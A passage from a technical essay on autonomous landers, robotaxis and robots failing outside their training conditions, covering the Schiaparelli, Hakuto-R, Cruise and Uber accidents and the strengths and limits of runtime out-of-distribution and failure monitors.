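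Tolker-Nielsen calls the flag's duration the fundamental cause, and says the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted the expected 15 milliseconds. The crash could therefore be seen as an ordinary component error, but the board also believed that the lander could potentially have landed safely after the orientation error, using the equipment it had. An altitude can't be negative during a descent or change from 3.7 km to below ground within a second, and a radar pointing at the sky would not have received echoes from the ground. The software had no rule that compared the estimate with any of these facts.

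### A Moon lander that rejected a correct reading

Hakuto-R Mission 1, a lander built by the Japanese company ispace, failed seven years later for a similar reason. The only detailed account is the company's own. ispace (2023) reports that on 26 April 2023 the lander flew over a cliff about 3 km high at the rim of a crater, and its measured altitude rose sharply. The reading was correct, but it differed from the software's estimate by more than a permitted amount, so a filter treated it as a sensor fault and ignored the altitude sensor from then on. SpaceNews identifies the sensor as a laser rangefinder.

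Engineers had added the filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. Such a filter can prevent a wrong estimate from being corrected. Once the estimate is off by more than the limit, the filter rejects correct readings and accepts only those with a similar error.

The lander completed its planned braking and was upright and moving at less than 1 m/s, as it should have been at the surface. But it was still about 5 km up, and at 1 m/s the remaining descent would have taken 83 minutes. It continued to descend slowly until its fuel ran out, and then it probably fell the rest of the way.

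The lander's behaviour was decisive in the sense used here because it persisted with a landing procedure for a surface that was not there, even though its speed alone would have looked cautious. Gentle commands are no safer than violent ones if they burn the fuel needed for the real landing.

ispace changed the landing site after the critical design review of February 2021. It ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately reproduce the terrain along the new route. The cliff was therefore within the mission the company had chosen to fly and outside the conditions it had properly simulated. A driverless car can end up in the same position if its operator adds a new district to its operational design domain without extending the simulator to match.

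The engineers of both landers had decided in advance to distrust the sensor if it disagreed with the software's estimate. Schiaparelli's engineers planned only for a faulty radar, and ispace's designed their filter on the assumption that the altitude sensor would be at fault. In both cases the sensor was right and the software's estimate was wrong. Detecting the disagreement didn't prevent the failures, because the software's response depended on an untested assumption about the cause.

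### A robotaxi that pulled over with a pedestrian underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were crossing an intersection in San Francisco side by side. The Nissan hit a pedestrian in its own lane and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then dragged her forward about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

Most of the public evidence comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the technical causes. Smith (2024) notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. Exponent relied on data supplied by Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), an outside engineer, interprets the same reports and combines their timelines.

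| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car sends its first braking and steering commands, at 31 km/h |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h, and its software records a side impact |
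| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 | Traction control responds to a wheel that spins because her body resists the car's motion |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

Cruise's software chose what to do after a collision based on the type of object hit, the point of impact and the estimated severity. The car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, which this appeared to be.

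To find the place of impact, the software used the position where its sensors had last tracked the object. At that moment the car's own body hid most of the pedestrian from the lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light. They could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car had stopped in the outermost lane, where a pullover should end, but the software did not accept the spot because a lane edge was mislabelled on the map.

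Higher confidence that the object was a pedestrian would not have prevented the pullover, because after a collision the system treated everything except motor vehicles and large objects as a vulnerable person. The decisive error was about position, so a runtime monitor that tracked only the confidence of the object labels would have missed it.

The car also had plenty of contrary information. Its left-side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. The anti-lock brakes had responded as a front wheel ran over her. The system had also tracked her for more than half a minute, then lost track of her moments after a collision a few metres away. Koopman argues that this history should have kept the car still until a remote operator had approved any movement. Instead, it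 set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Operators in Arizona connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then.

The car eventually stopped because of a monitor designed to detect malfunctions rather than people. One rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which put the car into a degraded state that made it stop. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m. The monitor worked because it compared the wheels' expected motion with their actual motion, which it could do without identifying the cause of the difference.

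### Could the Cruise car have avoided the first impact?

Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided all contact if it had requested braking no later than 0.78 seconds before the impact. The pedestrian landed in its lane at that moment, so a car that reacted only to her landing would have needed to react instantly. Braking any earlier than it did, at 0.25 seconds before the impact, might still have reduced her injuries.

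The consultancy concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with the consultancy's own calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when the robotaxi could have braked in time. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software had also calculated paths consistent with that collision, but it used them only to check whether either would cross the robotaxi's path, and neither did.

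Exponent judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. It also said an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on. The pullover is therefore much stronger evidence of the failure than the first collision.

It is less certain whether the situation was outside the training envelope. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covered the software of all 950 of its driverless vehicles, says that the defect could occur when a car hit someone who was already on or near the ground in front of it. Koopman reports that Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through such an incident, which suggests that nobody had designed for it. But the public copy of Exponent's report omits confidential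 business information, so outsiders can't fully compare the incident with the system's training data.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident. The components worked as designed, but the design did not cover this situation. The vehicle dragged the pedestrian while performing a pullover, a fallback meant to reduce the risk of stopping in traffic.

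### The Uber crash as a partial counterexample

On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo with an experimental Uber driving system killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that she was walking a bicycle.

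The car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before it, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of the findings. In between, it changed its classification of her several times but never identified her as a pedestrian. The system was not designed to handle pedestrians crossing where there was no crosswalk, although people do this every day.

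The changing labels did more damage than a steady wrong label might have. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that each time the label changed, the car treated the pedestrian as a new object and lost the record of her earlier movement. Speed cannot be calculated from a single position. With two positions recorded 0.7 m and half a second apart, a tracker can calculate that someone is walking across the road at 1.4 m/s and predict where she will be. A tracker that starts again after every relabelling may never be able to do this. Whenever the label was "unknown object", the software assumed that she was standing still.

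About a second before the impact, the system determined that it could not avoid the pedestrian. Hard braking could still have made the collision less severe, but a function called action suppression delayed the braking. Uber's engineers had added this function to prevent unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Volvo's automatic braking was switched off because its radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

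The system's labels were unstable, a visible sign of uncertainty, and it delayed when it should have braked. The car kept driving, as it would have under a confident system, because the engineers had not linked this uncertainty to its speed. A rule that slowed the car whenever a nearby object's label kept changing would have used that information.

Fortune (2019) reports that the safety driver, the last safeguard, was watching a video on a mobile device, and that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months earlier. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Uber told investigators that revised software would have identified the woman and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. If that is right, the sensors had supplied enough information and the fault lay in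 how the software used it. However, the claim is Uber's own, and Uber revised the software knowing which crash it had to prevent.

### When a crash does not count, or not yet

A crash by an autonomous vehicle isn't necessarily an example of this failure. According to preliminary information in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo robotaxi struck a 9-year-old pupil crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, which appears to reproduce Waymo's filing on the collision, says the pedestrian emerged from behind an SUV and the car braked hard. It gives a speed of 6 mph (10 km/h) and describes the injury as minor.

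By the operator's short account, the car responded correctly once the child was visible. That account can't settle whether the car had been driving too fast past vehicles that might hide children outside a school. Judging that would require knowing its speed over the preceding seconds and seeing some record of whether its software allowed for hidden pedestrians.

The YFQ-42A, an uncrewed combat aircraft prototype made by General Atomics, crashed in April 2026. In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president attributes the crash to a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot. That is too little information to count the crash as an example of this failure. An autopilot can also fail in familiar conditions, for example because a programmer entered a wrong unit, and more caution in unfamiliar conditions would not prevent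 that.

To count the crash as an example of this failure, investigators would have to compare the flight conditions with those in the autopilot's simulations and tests. They would also need the sensor readings, the autopilot's own estimates, the commands it sent and for how long, and the output of any monitor. Finding a plausible fault would not be enough. Schiaparelli's software, for example, also contained a sign error in its handling of saturated gyroscope readings. Tests after Schiaparelli crashed showed that the sign error had made no difference, because a large error in either direction would have been equally disastrous.

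Robotaxis also fail in the opposite way, by stopping in unusual conditions instead of pressing on. In December 2025, Waymo vehicles stalled in San Francisco during a power cut. Koopman mentions that Cruise had come into conflict with the city before the October collision, especially over congestion and interference with emergency responders. Whether a stop during a power cut is caution or a mistake depends on its cause, as with the test car that kept stopping beside a traffic cone. A car that stops because it can't tell who has the right of way is acting on real uncertainty.

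The two kinds of failure are linked through design. Cruise's pullover existed partly to keep damaged cars from blocking traffic, and Uber's action suppression existed to prevent needless emergency manoeuvres. Both were sensible answers to excessive caution, and both contributed to harm when the emergency was real. (A later section deals with the costs of stopping.)

### What accident reports cannot show

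We can't tell from accident reports how often this failure happens, because inquiries start when something has gone wrong. They rarely cover a car that slows down appropriately in an unfamiliar situation, or one that makes a firm, unsupported decision and avoids an accident by luck. Four well-documented cases show that the failure is possible, but dividing them by the number of autonomous vehicles and spacecraft would give a meaningless rate.

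Even for one company, the rate of such failures is uncertain. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that a collision with a risk of serious injury from this defect could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Quinn Emanuel put the fleet's total driving at over five million miles. One event in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true average of anywhere from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million, so the fleet's driving could barely test the estimate. Cruise had to derive it from past driving data and simulations, which could also be missing a situation that Cruise had overlooked.

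Sources also differ on how many pedestrian injuries involved Cruise vehicles. Quinn Emanuel called the October collision the first pedestrian injury in those five million miles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), a closing summary by the US road-safety regulator, lists five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of them with injuries. The counts may differ because they cover different periods or types of driving. The regulator drew its figures from 2,759 reports that Cruise itself had identified, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian.

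An official investigation may also end without answering its original question. NHTSA investigated whether Cruise vehicles were exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians, and closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had recalled the software and ceased operations. The recall corrected what the cars did after a collision but did not establish whether they had been cautious enough beforehand.

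Crash logs usually record what a system decided, but not how confident it was. Cruise's software labelled the collision a side impact, and the car would have pulled over whether the system had been 51% or 99% sure of that label. An altitude estimate of −3.6 km doesn't include a probability either. Accident reports can therefore show that a system acted decisively, and sometimes what evidence there was against its decision, but they can rarely show how confident it was. KataGo's lost games are more informative about confidence because the program recorded its estimated chance of winning at every move. Investigators could learn as much from a car only if its designers had made it calculate and store such an estimate before the crash.

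## Can a system detect that it has left its training envelope?

A system can often detect that it has left its training envelope, but current methods don't reliably separate dangerous changes from harmless ones. Some runtime monitors warned of simulated crashes several seconds ahead. They also raise false alarms, which can outnumber true ones by hundreds to one when unfamiliar conditions are rare. Some dangerous changes, such as black ice, barely alter what the sensors record.

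Nearly all of these monitors reduce the current situation to a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers often compare scores by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a random familiar one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so engineers can't use it alone to predict how many false alarms to expect.

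### Scores from inside the network

The monitors that need the least computation use the network's own output scores, such as the highest softmax probability, which can stay high on unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested output scores on 14 image classifiers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar photographs. On average, more than 60% of the unfamiliar photographs passed too. The scores worked even less well for a language model that judged how two sentences relate. The model was right 96.3% of the time on familiar data, but more than 92% of the sentence pairs from each of two other collections passed as familiar.

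Output scores can also make familiar inputs look unfamiliar. If a photograph shows both a desk and a laptop, a good classifier divides its probability between the two labels, which lowers the maximum. When Li and colleagues compared such multi-label photographs with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC for telling them apart was only about 0.6.

A second type of monitor measures distance in feature space. The features $e(x)$ are the numbers that the network computes just before its output. The monitor stores the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features normally vary. It then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

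$$d(x) = \min_c\, (e(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

Dividing by the normal variation makes small but unusual deviations count. A deviation of 0.5 in a single feature adds 25 to the distance if that feature typically varies by 0.1, but only 0.01 if it typically varies by 5.

The distance can only reflect what the network has learned to represent. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537. Even when the features do contain the difference, most of them are irrelevant and add noise. Keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images. Directions chosen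 for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others.

### Reconstructing the camera image

Another approach is to monitor the camera image. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. After training on familiar images, it rebuilds similar ones well and others badly, so the error indicates how unfamiliar an image is. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) presents SelfOracle, a monitor that uses this principle, and tests it in a driving simulator on cars that steer using camera images.

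First, the researchers drove ten laps on each of three tracks in normal conditions, which gave them 124,638 images. They trained the autoencoder on normal driving and computed its error for each image, the average squared difference between the original pixels $x$ and the rebuilt pixels $x'$:

$$e = \frac{1}{WHC} \sum (x - x')^2$$

Here $W$ and $H$ are the image's width and height, and $C$ is the number of colour channels.

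To set a threshold, the researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve for positive, lopsided data. Counting large errors would have given a poor estimate of the false-alarm rate, because they are rare in normal driving. In the researchers' example, the distribution had a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives an average error of 0.038. On that curve, 5% of normal images would exceed a threshold of 0.056, and 1% would exceed 0.065.

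While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the errors of the last few frames and compares the average with the threshold. It uses an average so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm.

The test covered three driving networks on the three tracks, in normal conditions and in seven combinations of darkness, rain, snow and fog. Stocco and colleagues divided the recordings into windows of about three seconds. An alarm counted as a correct prediction if it came in a window that ended about four seconds before the car left the road or hit something. The best version gave these results:

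| Intended false-alarm rate | Failures predicted | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, runs with altered conditions | Alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The curve predicted the false-alarm rate in normal conditions well at the 5% setting, where the actual rate was 4.6% per three-second window. That is still about 55 false alarms in an hour of ordinary driving. The stricter threshold reduces this to about two an hour but misses 44% of the failures.

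Stocco and colleagues report that SelfOracle can predict failures up to six seconds ahead, because its performance declined only slightly when they required earlier warnings. They advise caution because the simulator worsened the weather gradually, so an alarm six seconds before a crash may have been a response to the weather and not to anything specific to the crash.

### Which pixels affect the steering

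SelfOracle has no access to the network that steers the car, so it can't detect a faulty network on a familiar road. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) uses the steering network itself. It builds an attention map by calculating how much a small change in each pixel would alter the steering angle, averaged over 20 slightly noisy copies of the image. In normal driving, the pixels that most affect steering cluster along the edges of the lane, but shortly before a failure, many of them may lie in the background.

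One of the two best versions of ThirdEye measured how quickly the map changed from frame to frame. Its threshold allowed false alarms in 5% of normal one-second windows, or about 180 an hour. It predicted 98% of 349 simulated failures three seconds ahead, and 44% of its alarms were true. SelfOracle predicted 75% of the same failures, and 27% of its alarms were true.

About two thirds of the failures behind the 98% figure came from steering networks that the researchers had deliberately made faulty and then tested in normal sunshine, so the figure only partly measures how well ThirdEye detects unfamiliar conditions. ThirdEye predicted 100% of the failures in severe weather and 94% of those in milder bad weather, but only 30% and 33% of its alarms, respectively, were true.

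The cars drove at 30 mph (48 km/h), so they would cover about 40 m in three seconds. That is enough to stop on dry asphalt but less than half the distance needed on ice covered by a film of water. As far as the description of the test shows, the simulator's rain and snow changed only how the scene looked. Neither monitor was tested on a real car.

### Disagreement and surprise

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is another warning sign. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) built epistemic uncertainty into a driving planner and tested it on new kinds of road scene. The planner outperformed the alternatives they tried, but they claim only that it can detect and recover from some shifts.

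Li and colleagues object that disagreement among models measures uncertainty about the answer, not whether the input is unfamiliar. With unlimited familiar data, the models would all settle on the same solution and stop disagreeing, even on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, more training data made an uncertainty-based detector worse. However, they varied only the last layer of a network and kept its features fixed. Separately trained networks can also differ in their features, so the effect may be weaker for ordinary ensembles.

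Running several large networks also takes a lot of computation. Random network distillation takes less because it needs only two networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other is trained to copy its output on familiar data. The second network tends to copy the first poorly on inputs unlike those data, so the copying error serves as a score for how unfamiliar an input is.

A monitor can also predict the next sensor readings and compare them with the actual ones. Suppose the prediction assumes dry asphalt, but the car brakes fully at 50 km/h on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1. After 0.2 seconds, it should have slowed by about 1.6 m/s but has slowed by only 0.2 m/s. That difference is easy to measure even if the camera image looks normal. The wheel-speed check that finally stopped the Cruise robotaxi worked in a similar way. The drawback is that the monitor can detect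 the error only after the car has acted.

Predicting whole camera images is harder. One version of SelfOracle predicted each frame from the frames before it. It never raised a false alarm in normal conditions, but at the 5% setting it predicted only 10% of the failures.

Robots that plan several steps ahead allow a similar comparison between plans. A robot usually replaces its plan before finishing it, so the old and new plans overlap, and a large difference in the overlap suggests that something is wrong. A monitor called STAC makes this comparison using many sampled plans. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that each STAC check took 1.45 seconds with 256 plans per step, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for the paper's own score. In nearly all of the paper's simulated settings, STAC detected failures only after a successful run would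 typically have ended.

Finally, a separate language or vision model can check the scene or the robot's progress. Such a model has learned from much broader data than the robot, so it might recognise that a stop sign on a billboard is not a real stop sign. Xu and colleagues mention one monitor that classifies anomalies using a language model's internal representations, and another that calls a person when a language-model planner's options are ambiguous. STAC was originally paired with a vision-language model, but Xu and colleagues left that model out to keep the test close to real time, so their comparison doesn't show what it would have added. The checking model may also be wrong, and it may be wrong in the same cases as the robot if they learned from similar data.

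### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Fitting a curve to the scores, as SelfOracle does, works only if the curve has the right shape. Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming a shape. Suppose engineers record 99 successful runs, note the highest score in each, and use the 95th smallest of these as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

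This rate is per run, not per frame, so if every run lasts a minute, there will be about three false alarms an hour. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a score that does not respond to failures at all would satisfy it as well as a good one.

The calculation also requires exchangeability, which means that the probabilities would be the same wherever the new run appeared among the recorded ones. A change in conditions breaks this assumption, so the guarantee does not hold when the monitor is most needed.

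Xu and colleagues encountered this problem with real robot arms. Their conformal threshold varied over the course of a task, since a score that is normal while gripping a towel may be abnormal while folding it. They calibrated the threshold in familiar conditions, then either crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar blue spatula beside it or replaced the usual cleaning towel with a green one. Most of their monitors then flagged too many runs, and some flagged nearly every successful run.

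Calibrating on successful runs in the new conditions helped, but a robot meeting those conditions for the first time has no such runs. The original thresholds worked well in simulation, where the camera was shifted by 10 cm. Xu and colleagues note that many of the wrongly flagged successes were slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps have counted as failures.

### Why most alarms would be false

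A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate that catches 95% of unfamiliar frames sounds accurate. But a camera that records 10 frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a 5% rate means 1,800 false alarms an hour. If $\pi$ is the share of frames that are out-of-distribution (OOD), $r$ the share of those that the monitor catches, and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are true is

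$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1 - \pi) f}$$

If one frame in 10,000 is out-of-distribution (OOD), about one alarm in 500 (0.19%) is true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

Published tests can hide this problem because they contain so many failures. In SelfOracle's main test, about 6% of the windows came before a failure, and 28% of the alarms were true. If only one window in 10,000 came before a failure, about 0.17% of the alarms would be true, assuming the same detection rate and SelfOracle's false-alarm rate in normal conditions.

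Engineers can combine frames over time, for example by requiring alarms on five consecutive frames. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur about once every 89 hours. If one frame in 10,000 is OOD and these frames come in five-second stretches, a stretch occurs about every 14 hours, so there would be roughly six true alarms for every false one.

Consecutive frames are nearly identical, though, so false alarms tend to persist. If each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, the 1,800 false frames form about 180 stretches an hour. About 118 of these last at least five frames, which gives more than 1,600 false alarms for every true one. Combining frames removes isolated errors but not those with a lasting cause, such as low sun or an unusual building. It also delays the alarm, because the fifth frame comes 0.4 seconds after the first, and a car at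 50 km/h travels 5.6 m in that time.

Averaging can also hide a short warning. When ThirdEye used the highest score in each one-second window instead of the mean, it predicted 99% of failures on average, up from 67%, and a larger share of its alarms were true. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a method that accumulates evidence across frames. It calculates a conformal p-value for each frame, roughly the share of familiar frames that are at least as strange, and combines these into a running score that grows when p-values stay low. This method suits persistent changes better than brief ones, and its score can still grow in response to a harmless change.

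The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what follows an alarm, which a later section covers. For example, a car can ease off the accelerator in response to false alarms far more often than it can make an emergency stop.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Suppose a robot learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. Its images are unfamiliar, but the ceiling's color doesn't affect where it can drive. McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* to argue that a monitor should respond only to changes that matter for the task.

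The researchers tested the idea on recordings from a small real car. They trained their networks on images from one building and then tested them on 29,138 motions from another, with different hallway widths, floors and walls. Each monitor could call for human help, which the researchers assumed always prevented a crash. One monitor used only the novelty of the image, while others predicted the time to a collision from the image and the planned steering. The researchers compared the monitors at equal levels of autonomy, meaning the share of time the car drives without help.

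| Monitor | Crashes averted at 50% autonomy | Crashes averted at 90% autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the image | 23.6% | 7.6% |
| One collision predictor | 85.3% | 50.7% |
| One collision predictor plus novelty | 81.3% | 7.6% |
| Ensemble of collision predictors | 89.6% | 65.2% |
| Ensemble using translated images | 91.4% | 64.0% |

A monitor that called for help at random half the time would avert roughly half the crashes. The novelty score did worse, and adding it to a collision predictor reduced the number of crashes averted.

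The last row is McAllister and colleagues' proposed method. An autoencoder translates each unfamiliar image into several familiar-looking ones, and the ensemble predicts collisions for all of them. If only the ceiling has changed, the translations may differ in colour but lead to the same prediction. If there is a strange object ahead, the translations may show it as different things, and the predictions may differ too. Here, translation raised the ensemble's score by at most two percentage points, and at 90% autonomy it slightly lowered it. Most of the improvement over the novelty score came from predicting collisions.

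A harmful change and a harmless one can look much the same. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection* used 105 simulated drives in which attackers had painted two black lines on the road to mislead the steering network. The car crashed in 69 of them and got through the other 36. The study does not show how to tell from the images alone which drives would end in a crash.

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) detects changes from the robot's performance instead of its images. Training provides a guaranteed limit on how badly the policy performs on average, for example how often it collides, in environments like those in training. If performance in a new place is too poor to be consistent with that limit, the monitor flags a change that affects the task. New lighting doesn't trigger it unless the robot performs worse. But the robot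 has to perform badly before the monitor can detect the change, which is more acceptable when the result is a dropped object than a car crash.

*InFeR* (2025) builds the detector into a robot's navigation policy instead. Its test set had 180 trajectories, half normal and half ending in failure. Half of the 180 were in new office and garden environments. Including normal runs in unfamiliar places makes the test useful, because a monitor that only detects new places would raise false alarms on those runs.

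### What no monitor can detect

A monitor can't detect a change that leaves no trace in its input. If black ice looks exactly like wet asphalt, a camera-based monitor will flag the same share of both. The general rule is

$$r - f \le \mathrm{TV}$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$, the total variation distance, measures how much the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. If it is 0.1, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch at most 15% of the unfamiliar inputs, however large its network. Only additional information, such as wheel slip, can raise that limit.

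Even when the inputs differ, the best detector depends on what the unfamiliar ones are like. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single number $x$. Familiar values follow a normal distribution centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar values follow the same distribution centred on 2. Ranking values by their distance from 0, as a perfect model of the familiar data would, gives an AUROC of 0.86. Ranking larger values as stranger gives 0.92, although it ignores the fact that very low values are also unusual in the familiar data. But if the unfamiliar values are centred on −2 instead, the second method scores only 0.08, while the first still scores 0.86.

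A density model that estimates more accurately how common each familiar input is does not necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) depend on the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, and familiar data provide only the denominator. When Li and colleagues deliberately made a model of image features fit the familiar data less well, its detection improved steadily.

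*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar data in several general settings, including some in which familiar and unfamiliar data overlap. It also identifies conditions under which detection is learnable, so the results rule out a universal detector but not a useful one for a restricted problem.

Engineers might train a system on examples of unfamiliar inputs so that it learns to detect others. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. In another experiment, training a network to be uncertain about a broad set of unfamiliar images reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar ones by more than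 10%. A car trained this way might raise more alarms in fog partly because it had become worse at driving in fog.

Detection improves slowly as networks get larger. Even the largest network Li and colleagues tested, trained on images from across the internet, had an irreducible detection error of more than 5% on a difficult set, because some familiar and unfamiliar images had indistinguishable features.

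Their conclusion that existing detectors measure the wrong thing is persuasive when the task is to identify where an input came from. But a robot must predict whether its next action will fail, which is a different problem. A detector could be poor at recognising unfamiliar images and still give useful warnings of failure, as the collision predictors did.

### Detecting failure in robots that follow instructions

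Recent work on robot arms often tries to detect failure directly. Many of these robots use vision-language-action models, which build on large models trained on images and text and turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed on 80 to 90% of attempts at tasks they trained on but on only 30 to 60% at new ones. Treating every attempt at a new task as a failure would therefore be wrong 30 to 60% of the time.

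*SAFE* trains a small additional network on successful and failed runs to predict failure from the policy's internal features. Running the network adds less than a millisecond per step. The researchers left some tasks out of its training to test whether it works on new ones. The table gives each score's AUROC on those held-out tasks for two policies in LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. AUROC measures how well a score separates failed runs from successful ones.

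| Score | OpenVLA | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of any action token | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Random network distillation | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| Variation among ten sampled actions | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Distance to features of past runs | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| STAC, with ten sampled plans | not applicable | 0.85 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| SAFE, version with memory | 0.72 | 0.84 |

SAFE had the best average across four combinations of policy and simulator, but was not the best in every one. OpenVLA's probabilities for its own actions were barely better than chance. Simple feature distances did much better than Li and colleagues' criticism might suggest, perhaps because they used examples of failed runs as well as successful ones.

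On a real robot arm, SAFE raised alarms when the policy froze or an object slipped from the gripper. These alarms are useful, but they show that a task is going wrong, not necessarily that the robot has left its training envelope. The study didn't test whether a detector trained in simulation works on a real robot.

Collecting failed runs is expensive and sometimes dangerous, so Xu and colleagues built their failure detector, FAIL-Detect, using only successful ones. Its best score estimates how unusual the robot's observations are. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing gives 50%. Choosing the best score in each setting gave about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. Those figures are somewhat optimistic, because engineers would have to choose a score before knowing which one works best. The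 learned scores also sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was closed, than on the camera images.

More recent evidence is kinder to the policy's own confidence. Some vision-language-action models divide movements into discrete tokens and assign a probability to each. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Instincts*, analysed 2,000 runs of OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA, on LIBERO tasks. They averaged the logarithm of the action probabilities over each run:

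$$c = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Runs with higher average confidence succeeded more often. The researchers then trained policies to imitate their own most confident runs, without telling them which runs had succeeded, and raised the average success rate of the discrete-action models to 97.2%. This improvement would be hard to explain if confidence were unrelated to success.

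The near-chance result in *SAFE* doesn't necessarily contradict this. *SAFE* tested an earlier model, and its main test used the highest uncertainty in a run instead of the average. A single uncertain movement can occur in a run that otherwise goes well. Part of the correlation Chen and colleagues found may come from differences between tasks, since an easy task could produce both confident actions and frequent success.

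A correlation with success doesn't make the confidence calibrated, either. If a policy's confidence ranges from 90% to 99% while its success rate ranges from 40% to 80%, higher confidence still goes with more success, but every confidence figure is too high. Chen and colleagues found that raw confidence alone was an inadequate reward in training. They also averaged confidence over the whole run, so the result comes too late to prevent a failure. Their runs came from a standard set of simulated tasks, so the correlation may not hold for a robot in conditions unlike its training.

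## Can a system be trained to act cautiously in unfamiliar conditions?

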